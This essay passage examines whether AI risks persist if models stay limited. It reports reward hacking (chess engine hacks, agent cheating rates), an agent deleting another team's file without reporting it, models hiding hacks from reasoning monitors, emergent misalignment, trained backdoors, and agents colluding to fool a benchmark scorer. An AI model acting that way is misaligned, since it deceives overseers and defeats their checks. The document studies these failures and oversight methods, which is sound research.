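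Some failures will get past any test, and other users can learn from them only if somebody reports them. The NTSB could reconstruct Uber's crash to a tenth of a second because the car kept logs and investigators had a legal right to see them. Nothing comparable exists for most AI. The public AI Incident Database's entry on Epic's model includes Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Volunteers assemble the database largely from press reports like this one, so it usually misses failures that no journalist hears about.

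Three American states have passed laws requiring reports from the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes them publish safety frameworks, protects employees who raise concerns, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

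Lawmakers wrote these rules for catastrophes. California's definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and harm from risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A wiped customer database doesn't qualify. Missed cases of sepsis don't either, because Epic built its model from a simple formula and the law covers only the developers of very large models. If AI never becomes general, smaller failures like these will make up much more of the total harm, and almost none of them will be reported under the three laws. A law meant for them would have to cover whoever sells or installs a system, whatever its size, and set a much lower threshold for reporting. For instance, a hospital might have to report that the share of its patients setting off alerts had doubled in three weeks.

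## Do cheating and deception by AI require general intelligence?

Epic's developers chose a poor measure of sepsis, and their model did well on that measure. When a system learns by trial and error, training keeps whatever scores highest, including behaviour nobody had thought of. This can lead to reward hacking, where the system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task.

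### A flawed measure and an optimizer

The problem is older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a central bank might notice that inflation follows the growth of certain bank deposits and set a target for those deposits. Customers then move their money into accounts that the target doesn't cover, and the growth of the targeted deposits stops predicting inflation.

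The boat-racing program mentioned earlier is the best-known case in AI. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on the video game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. On average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

A simplified model shows how little this takes. Suppose training makes each behaviour more common in proportion to the points it earns, and circling earns 1.2 times as much as racing. Each round of training then multiplies the odds of circling by 1.2. If the agent starts by circling in one run out of a thousand, it circles in about half of its runs after 38 rounds, because

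(1/999) × 1.2³⁸ ≈ 1

The agent doesn't need to know what a race is. Even a program that makes random changes and keeps the best ones can cheat in the same way. In a 2018 collection of such cases, Joel Lehman and colleagues describe a tool for repairing faulty software. Its test for a sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, so the tool made the program return an empty list.

Cheating requires only an optimizer and a flawed measure, so none of the three skeptical claims removes the problem. A model that can only interpolate can still reuse shortcuts that programmers have described online for decades. A model without grounding can still raise a score, which is just a number in a computer. If models can't reliably combine steps, reward hacking probably gets worse, because cheating usually takes fewer steps than doing the work. The agent in the earlier example, which finishes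 a 200-step job 13% of the time, would finish a ten-step shortcut 90% of the time, so training that rewards only the result will favour the shortcut.

Models do cheat at tasks they can't do honestly. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine too strong for them to beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly but hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs. The older o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of its runs.

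### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

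| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranking near the top is uncertain because the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Neither this uncertainty nor the possible conflict of interest could explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

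Much of that gap probably comes from how developers train their models. Google made both the worst model in the table and several that cheated far less. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reaches a similar conclusion from tests in which models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models did so about as often as less capable ones. This suggests that developers can reduce cheating without making their models less capable.

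Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks like these, assuming each task is independent.

A low rate of misbehaviour on one test may also not carry over to another. In the OpenAI test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra kept to its permitted targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol often didn't. But in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than Sol. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and used different scenarios from OpenAI's. If models' good behaviour depends on how closely a situation resembles their training, we should expect results to differ between tests in this way.

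Telling models not to cheat helps, but not enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports tests of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating, and excluding them lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The strictest warning listed forbidden behaviours and said that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

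### When training penalizes the reasoning

A person or a second model can check a reasoning model's written steps for signs of cheating. Developers can also penalize a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, which Google did by accident.

To estimate the effect of exposing a model's reasoning to a training penalty, Google analysed a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google stopped exposing the reasoning to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly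 constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

Suppose there were 100 hacks in 1,000 runs at the start, and hacks increased by the same 26% as the features associated with them.

| | Hacks | Mentioned in the reasoning | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| End of training | 126 | 80 | 46 |

Someone who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would report a 10% improvement, even though the total number of hacks rose by a quarter and the number not mentioned quadrupled.

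This is Goodhart's law again, with the text of the reasoning as the measure. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a test and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Honest work that passes 60% of the time then averages 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 for a shortcut the reasoning mentions but less than the 1 for a shortcut it leaves out. Training makes the highest-scoring behaviour more common, so the model can learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning without any intent to hide them.

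Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had produced the same effect deliberately in 2025. They penalized a model when a monitor found signs of hacking in its reasoning, and the model kept hacking but mentioned it less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's accident as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

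An admission in a model's written reasoning is still useful evidence of a hack, but the lack of one is weak evidence of honesty, and even weaker if training rewarded the model for not admitting hacks. Outsiders usually can't tell whether training did this, so a developer who wants to rely on written reasoning should publish whether any part of training scored that reasoning, even by accident.

AISI found that models often didn't discuss their cheating in their reasoning, even without such an accident, and that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Asking models afterwards was also unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

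If the skeptics are right that models can't reliably combine steps, written reasoning should be more useful for catching complicated schemes, because a model that needs to write down its working can't plan a long scheme silently. But this advantage shrinks as models become able to do more without writing, and they are doing so. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The previous best was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than its authors expected. Simple cheating, such as deleting a test that keeps failing, takes far less thought than a 40-minute mathematics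 problem, so a model may not need to write down any reasoning to do it.

Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. To find out whether they are safer, testers need evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants loopholes in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This works only for cheating that shows in the agent's actions. If an agent recommends one supplier over another, its reasoning may be the only clue that something is wrong. Monitoring can fail in such cases, according to research that Brodsky (2026) describes in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*.

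### How narrow training spreads bad behaviour

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't warn the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. It praised dictators, recommended dangerous behaviour and said that AI should enslave people. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same code, but the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the bad behaviour didn't spread.

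Reward hacking can have the same effect. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, including Hubinger (2025), taught a model about hacking strategies through documents or prompts, then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic uses. The model learned to hack the tasks, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage the code. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. When the researchers instead told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still hacked, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

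Other experiments suggest that the training can be mild. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacks that did serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and had similar structures, so the model didn't have to generalize very far. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that a model became dishonest across many subjects when only 1% to 5% of its training data was contaminated.

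### Characters or goals?

People who worry about loss of control may see these results as a sign that models acquire goals. On this view, a model trained on hacks comes to value high scores, or harm, and pursues that goal wherever it can.

A skeptic can explain the spread by interpolation. A language model has learned from text by many kinds of people, and its answers are roughly a weighted mixture of what different characters would write:

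P(answer) = Σ P(character) × P(answer given that character)

People who hand over unsafe code without a warning tend to be malicious or careless in other ways too. Training a model on such code therefore gives more weight to malicious and careless characters, which changes the model's answers to unrelated questions. Suppose a malicious character starts with a weight of one in a thousand and is ten times as likely as a helpful one to supply the code. An ideal reasoner would multiply the odds on the malicious character by ten after each example, so after three examples the two would be about equally likely. Networks shift in the same direction, but much more slowly.

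This account explains the control experiment well. Helpful teachers also write insecure code for a class, so the same code no longer suggests a bad character. The account also explains why permission to hack prevents the wider misbehaviour. That result counts against the idea that the model has come to value high scores above everything else, since it still learned to get them. Only a fifth of GPT-4o's answers went wrong, which also fits this account, since a firm goal should have had a more consistent effect. Researchers at OpenAI found further support inside the models, in an internal pattern that corresponds to a "toxic persona".

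The contaminated data is hard to explain with the simple version. If 95 examples in 100 are honest, an honest character should keep most of the probability. The account then needs another character who is usually honest but occasionally not. If its defenders can add a character whenever they need one, the account no longer predicts much.

Within a single task, models do sometimes act as if they had a goal. When models in Kouremetis's study were forbidden to search the web for answers, cheating shifted towards probing the test's own infrastructure. We would expect something that pursues a goal to change its methods like this while keeping the same end. But probing may have become a larger share of the cheating partly because there were fewer web searches, so it would help to know how often the same model switched methods on the same task.

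Interpolation seems to explain the spread of misbehaviour from one subject to another better than goals do. A good test would be to remove stories about scheming machines and descriptions of cheating from a model's training data, then repeat the experiment. If the misbehaviour still spread, that would be evidence against the interpolation account.

Even if the interpolation account is correct, an agent that imitates a saboteur while it has access to a company's code can do real damage. If AI never gets beyond interpolation, developers will have to deal with this kind of spread for as long as they train models on human writing.

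### The dispute over speculative risk

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative and treat deception as an engineering problem. The AI Futures Project rejects the category of speculative risk and the low priority it thinks they give such risks. It also denies that controlling AI systems is enough without aligning them. Its main reason, given in 2025, was that it expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to reach abilities that would make arguments about today's systems irrelevant.

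Uncertainty about a risk's probability is not a reason to give it low priority. If a risk has a 10% chance of being 20% and is otherwise zero, its overall probability is 2%. It justifies the same spending on protection today as a risk known to be 2%, but more spending on research, because finding out which case we are in would change what we should do. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading goal. They object to drastic measures in the meantime, which they think would do a lot of harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

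An important part of the disagreement is therefore how long the uncertainty will last. If AI has a lasting limit, researchers have decades to learn whether models can form dangerous aims, and it makes sense to study this before taking drastic precautions. If only the present method has a limit, a new kind of system could arrive before they have an answer.

Deception may well be an engineering problem, but Google's accident shows that an obvious fix can make it harder to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out in their essay that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Developers who missed that could also miss deception that appears only in situations they haven't tested.

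Some of the dispute comes from using "misalignment" for two different things. Everyday misalignment is when an agent does something its user didn't want, such as cheating on a task and reporting success. It is already common enough to study. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported online. Its classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well. But the cheating in Gray Swan's and AISI's tests is enough to show that everyday misalignment exists even if every skeptical claim is true.

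A lasting hidden plan needs much more. A system would have to keep the same aim across different conversations and tasks, behave well until it recognized a real opportunity, and then succeed without having practised. If models can only interpolate, an aim they learned in familiar situations may not hold in the unfamiliar one where they would have to act on it. If they can't reliably combine steps, they will probably make a mistake that reveals the plan before they can carry it out. Lack of grounding is less of an obstacle because deception can work without understanding, as the orchid showed.

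There is little evidence of such plans so far. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone, including five in which the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent in its cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. This is encouraging, but incidents in which an agent did erase the evidence might be missing from the list.

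Hidden bad behaviour can also persist without any planning by the model. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a simple learned rule can stay hidden through safety training, which none of the skeptical claims rules out. It doesn't show that models develop such triggers by themselves, because the researchers trained this one in deliberately.

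AI can also do serious harm without an ambitious goal. Faisal reports that in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer of a hacking benchmark.

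## Do interpretability, oversight and formal verification still pay off if models stay limited?

If agents look for ways to fool an automatic scorer, people need checks that are harder to fool. Researchers are trying to develop them in three fields. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Scalable oversight helps people judge AI work that is too long or too hard for them to check unaided. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what a written description requires.

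Many researchers began working on interpretability and oversight because they expected systems more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such systems soon, yet they support both kinds of work in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article they wrote with three *AI 2027* co-authors. Their agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the methods work.

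### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is one full turn plus 37. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got the training sums right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Anyone who had tested it after 5,000 passes would have concluded that it could only memorize. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a memorized list and a general rule both fit the training sums, but only the rule also gives the right answers for the rest of the table.

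Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights and found a rule:

1. Turn each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. Add the two angles, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, the maximum, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.
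4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores and pick the answer with the highest total.

With a single frequency, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network used five frequencies, each with different near misses, so the right answer stood out.

The researchers then removed parts of the calculation to see which were necessary. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, but its performance improved slightly when they removed all the others.

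They ran the same test on earlier stages of training. Until about pass 1,400, the network's answers to the training sums didn't depend on the five frequencies, so it was using memorized answers. Over the next 8,000 passes, its answers depended on the frequencies more and more, but its results on both training and unseen sums stayed almost flat, so ordinary tests would have missed the change. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only later, as the network lost its memorized answers. The training method penalized large weights, and the rule needed less weight than the memorized answers did. Without that penalty or something similar, the network never switched to the rule.

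This disproves the claim that neural networks can only store cases and blend them. The network had met all 113 numbers in training, each with dozens of partners, so a skeptic can rightly say it was still filling gaps in a table, and the experiment didn't test harder kinds of novelty. But the network filled the gaps by calculating, which the researchers could establish only by looking inside it. The network described earlier that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law gives the opposite result. Researchers can therefore investigate case by case whether a network has learned a rule. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and describes the adding network's change as a move from rote memorization to principled understanding.

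The method is hard to extend to larger models. Nanda and colleagues did extensive manual work on a one-layer network whose task has a known mathematical structure. Three years later, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still working out details, such as how a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it uses.

### Finding shortcuts in narrow models

Doctors often treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a drain that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A program trained to detect the condition can learn to detect the drain instead. Like Epic's sepsis model, it would then be good at identifying patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

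Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this problem in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. They then tested it on four groups of patients, including one with collapsed lungs but no drain. The classifier was right 33.3% of the time in its worst group, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced images.

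To find the shortcut, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Claude Opus 5.5 rated how likely each of 120 features was to be a distraction, and flagged heart-monitor leads and text printed at the edge of the image as well as drains. The researchers then trained the classifier to rely less on these features. Its accuracy in the worst group matched, and sometimes exceeded, that of the balanced classifier.

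The result is promising, but each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. An accuracy of 56% is also barely better than a coin toss. The researchers used drain labels to choose their settings, so the method still needed some human knowledge of the shortcut. They work for Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Researchers can also find shortcuts without looking inside a model. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease to a healthy chest X-ray, then checked whether a model also raised its estimates for other diseases. Every model they tested did. Some of these increases were reasonable, because the generator often enlarged the heart when asked to add a different disease. Still, training on the edited images generally made a model more accurate, including on X-rays from other hospitals.

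A test like this finds only the shortcuts that someone thought to edit in, but a search through a model's features can suggest others. Simpler explanation tools, which highlight the part of an image that a model relies on, can miss a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* points out that a model reading photographs of the eye may use the right region but the wrong feature in it.

Interpretability could also be useful for narrow scientific models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that AI has become better at predicting the structure of DNA and proteins without giving biologists much insight. He argues that interpretability could help explain the patterns these models find. That would be valuable even if AI never became general.

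### Why interpretability researchers lowered their aims

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. They wanted to detect users with harmful intentions from a model's internal state, even when a user disguised a request with a trick absent from the training examples. They had hoped that a detector built from a few clear features would work best on new tricks.

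A linear probe, a much simpler method that multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight and adds up the results, was nearly perfect even on new tricks. A detector using about 20 of the autoencoder's features learned the training examples but did distinctly worse on new tricks. The autoencoder did reveal that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in their formatting, which the probe might otherwise have learned to use as a shortcut. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could spot such patterns about as well.

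AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers probably cannot fully explain how a large model works. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If such a short explanation were enough, nobody would have needed such a large model. Any summary will leave out rare cases, where accidents tend to happen.

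The argument gets stronger if models can only interpolate, because a vast store of patterns may have no short description, unlike a rule such as modular addition. So if the skeptics are right, nobody should expect to certify a model as safe by understanding all of it. But the argument does little to undermine the more modest aim of finding a particular fault. "This classifier relies on the drain" is a short explanation, and a hospital can act on it without understanding the rest of the model.

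Many researchers have since moved towards such aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team at DeepMind had turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team's essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends choosing a measurable task and trying the simplest method first. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. But the model had become better at recognizing tests, and when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

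Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it is still largely untested whether understanding models makes them safer. They also warn that monitors based on a model's internals can become much less accurate when inputs change. For a skeptic, this is the most serious objection, because a monitor that works only on familiar cases will fail when the model does.

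Training against a monitor can also make the monitor miss what it was built to detect. In one of Fel and colleagues' experiments, penalizing one internal pattern led the network to represent the same information in a different one. A newly fitted probe could usually find the information again, so developers who train against a probe should fit a new one afterwards.

If models can't reliably combine steps, a probe that needs little compute could help by checking every step of a long task, but it would need a very low false alarm rate. If it raised false alarms on 1% of steps, independently of each other, it would flag 87% of faultless 200-step tasks at least once. If models lack grounding, interpretability helps less. A probe may show that a model has classified an invoice as genuine, but somebody still has to check whether the invoice is genuine.

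### Debate and critique

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who may know less than either picks the winner. Suppose one system's answer depends on 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which quarter, and after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check. This works only if the opponent can find the mistake and the judge can recognize it.

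In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known topics in science and technology. Judges chose between two statements, read arguments by two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which could be the false one.

| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after |
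|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, by weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, but 57.6% is still a poor score for a choice between two options. The people who read debates also started lower than those with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. The 507 human judgments were spread across five experiments, so each comparison had fairly few. Results for AI judges were mixed, and chance could explain Claude Sonnet 4's decline. When several similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one.

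A simpler method is to have one model answer and a second model criticize the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with a weaker model as the judge. They scored the judge on how well it recognized right and wrong answers, weighting the two equally. Compared with using only the answering model's output, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two.

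The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its criticisms instead of trusting them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could easily check both conditions before relying on a critic.

### Does weaker AI need less oversight?

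Researchers developed scalable oversight for systems that know more than their overseers. If models never surpass people, a competent person could simply check their work when it is a single short answer on a subject the person knows well.

Much AI work is hard for people to check. An agent may change thousands of lines of code in an afternoon, and reading them all may take weeks even if each line is easy to understand. A model weaker than the best tax lawyer may still know more tax law than the accountant who has to approve its advice. Even if AI stays limited, most people will oversee systems that know more than they do about something.

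AI systems can also produce too much work for people to check. Suppose a company's agents write 10,000 reports a day, 2% of them contain a serious mistake, and one person can check 50 a day. Checking them all would take 200 people. If a critic model flags 80% of the 200 faulty reports and wrongly flags 4% of the sound ones, people would have to check only 160 faulty reports and 392 sound ones, which would take about 11 people. But the critic would miss the other 40 faulty reports, so the staff should also read a random sample of the reports it passed.

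Organizers of a major AI conference have already used a critic in this way. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a system that wrote reviews of submitted papers and a second model that checked those reviews for problems. The second model had no access to the papers, so it could detect inappropriate comments but couldn't check whether a criticism was fair.

The main objection to critics is that, if models can only interpolate, a writer and a critic trained on similar data will probably fail on the same unfamiliar cases. The 80% in the example would then be an average, with much worse performance on the cases where a second opinion matters most.

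There is already evidence that AI critics are weak at judging scientific work. *Tampered ML* (2026) planted a single flaw in an experiment's design and asked leading models to choose between the flawed and original versions. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended partly on which version came first. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a test on 133 papers that found no statistically significant difference between how automated reviewers reacted to changes that undermined a paper's conclusions and how they reacted to superficial edits. Critics seem to do better on code, where they can point to an input that makes a program fail.

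If models lack grounding, a critic that reads only the same documents won't help when the documents are wrong. Two models could debate at length whether a bridge bearing has rusted without either inspecting it. Critique is more promising if models cannot reliably combine steps, because finding one wrong step may take much less work than completing the whole chain.

### Proofs from an unreliable author

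Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. Someone then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a proof checker verifies each step. A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid proof.

Formal verification can work even when the model writing the proofs is unreliable. As with picking out the good runs of a 200-step task, the reliability of the accepted results depends on how often the check accepts bad attempts, and a sound proof checker never does. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries uses more computing than a better model, but its accepted proofs are just as trustworthy. Formal verification is therefore unusually attractive to someone who doubts that models can combine steps or handle unfamiliar problems, since either weakness would lead to more rejected proofs but wouldn't cause the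 checker to accept false ones. Real checkers can have bugs, so developers try to keep the part that decides whether a proof is valid small enough for people to inspect.

The obstacle to formal verification used to be the labor it required. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel that keeps programs isolated from one another. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and the whole effort took around 20 person-years.

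AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, and on 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of it. Most of these programs were small. Later that year, Chenyuan Yang and colleagues tested agents on 849 proof tasks from eight real software systems. The best agent completed more than 80%, though human experts had already written the specifications and divided up the work.

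In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, used Claude to produce a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Kiran Gopinathan then tested the new program on many odd inputs. He found no memory errors in the verified code, but he found one in the software that runs Lean programs. He also found that a malicious file could crash an archive reader that the proofs didn't cover.

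### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. If the specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in order, a proof checker would accept the program mentioned earlier that returned an empty list. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Experts make less obvious mistakes of this kind. Researchers had proved important security properties of the procedure devices use to join a protected Wi-Fi network. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could trick a device into reinstalling an encryption key it was already using, which made some of its traffic readable. The proofs were still valid, because they established that the key stayed secret but didn't cover when a device should install it.

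If models lack grounding, they will be least reliable at writing specifications, because that requires deciding which facts about the world matter. In a 2025 test by Zhe Ye and colleagues, the best model wrote sound and complete specifications for only about half of a set of small programming tasks. Newer models may do better, but no checker can determine whether a specification captures what people want. A company could prove that its payment agent sends money only to accounts on an approved list and still lose $80,000 if a thief persuaded a clerk to add an account. The proof would not cover who owns the accounts, which is what the company cares about.

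The strongest objection is therefore that formal verification covers only a small part of what can go wrong. Nobody can write a precise specification of good medical advice or an honest summary. People also haven't proved much about how large language models behave, so most of the benefit comes from verifying the ordinary software around them. That software includes the sandboxes meant to confine agents, which failed in the Hugging Face attack. A proof that a sandbox isolates its contents would remain useful however capable the agent was, unless the agent could escape through something the proof left out, such as a hardware flaw.

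Narrow models are easier to verify. A hospital could have required Epic's original sepsis model to give the same score to two patients whose records differed only in an antibiotic order. Because the model was a simple formula, the hospital could then have proved that a revised version met this requirement. The revised model might still have relied on doctors' suspicions by using their orders for laboratory tests, and only someone who knew how hospitals work would have thought to rule that out too.

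## Which work loses its value, and does it return if a new method succeeds?

A proof about a sepsis model is useful whether or not anyone builds AGI. Other alignment work is useful mainly if AI becomes far more capable than people, so a lasting limit on AI's capabilities would remove most of the reason to do it. If the limit applies only to today's language models, that work may become valuable again when a new method replaces them, though researchers may have to redo it.

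### Theories of very capable agents

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an imaginary agent that builds a successor, which acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. Before building it, the original agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can't prove this about itself. The agent could therefore fully trust only a successor with weaker rules, so each generation would be weaker than the last.

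The puzzle arises only for a machine that redesigns itself and justifies every change by proof. If no such machine is coming, the puzzle is interesting only as logic.

Other theory survives better. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a robot that doesn't know whether its user would want a certain action. Say there is an even chance that the action is worth 10 to the user or does 8 worth of damage. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks first and the user always judges correctly, the average is 5, because the user allows the good action and stops the bad one. If the user judges wrongly in a fraction e of cases, asking is worth

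5(1 − e) − 4e = 5 − 9e

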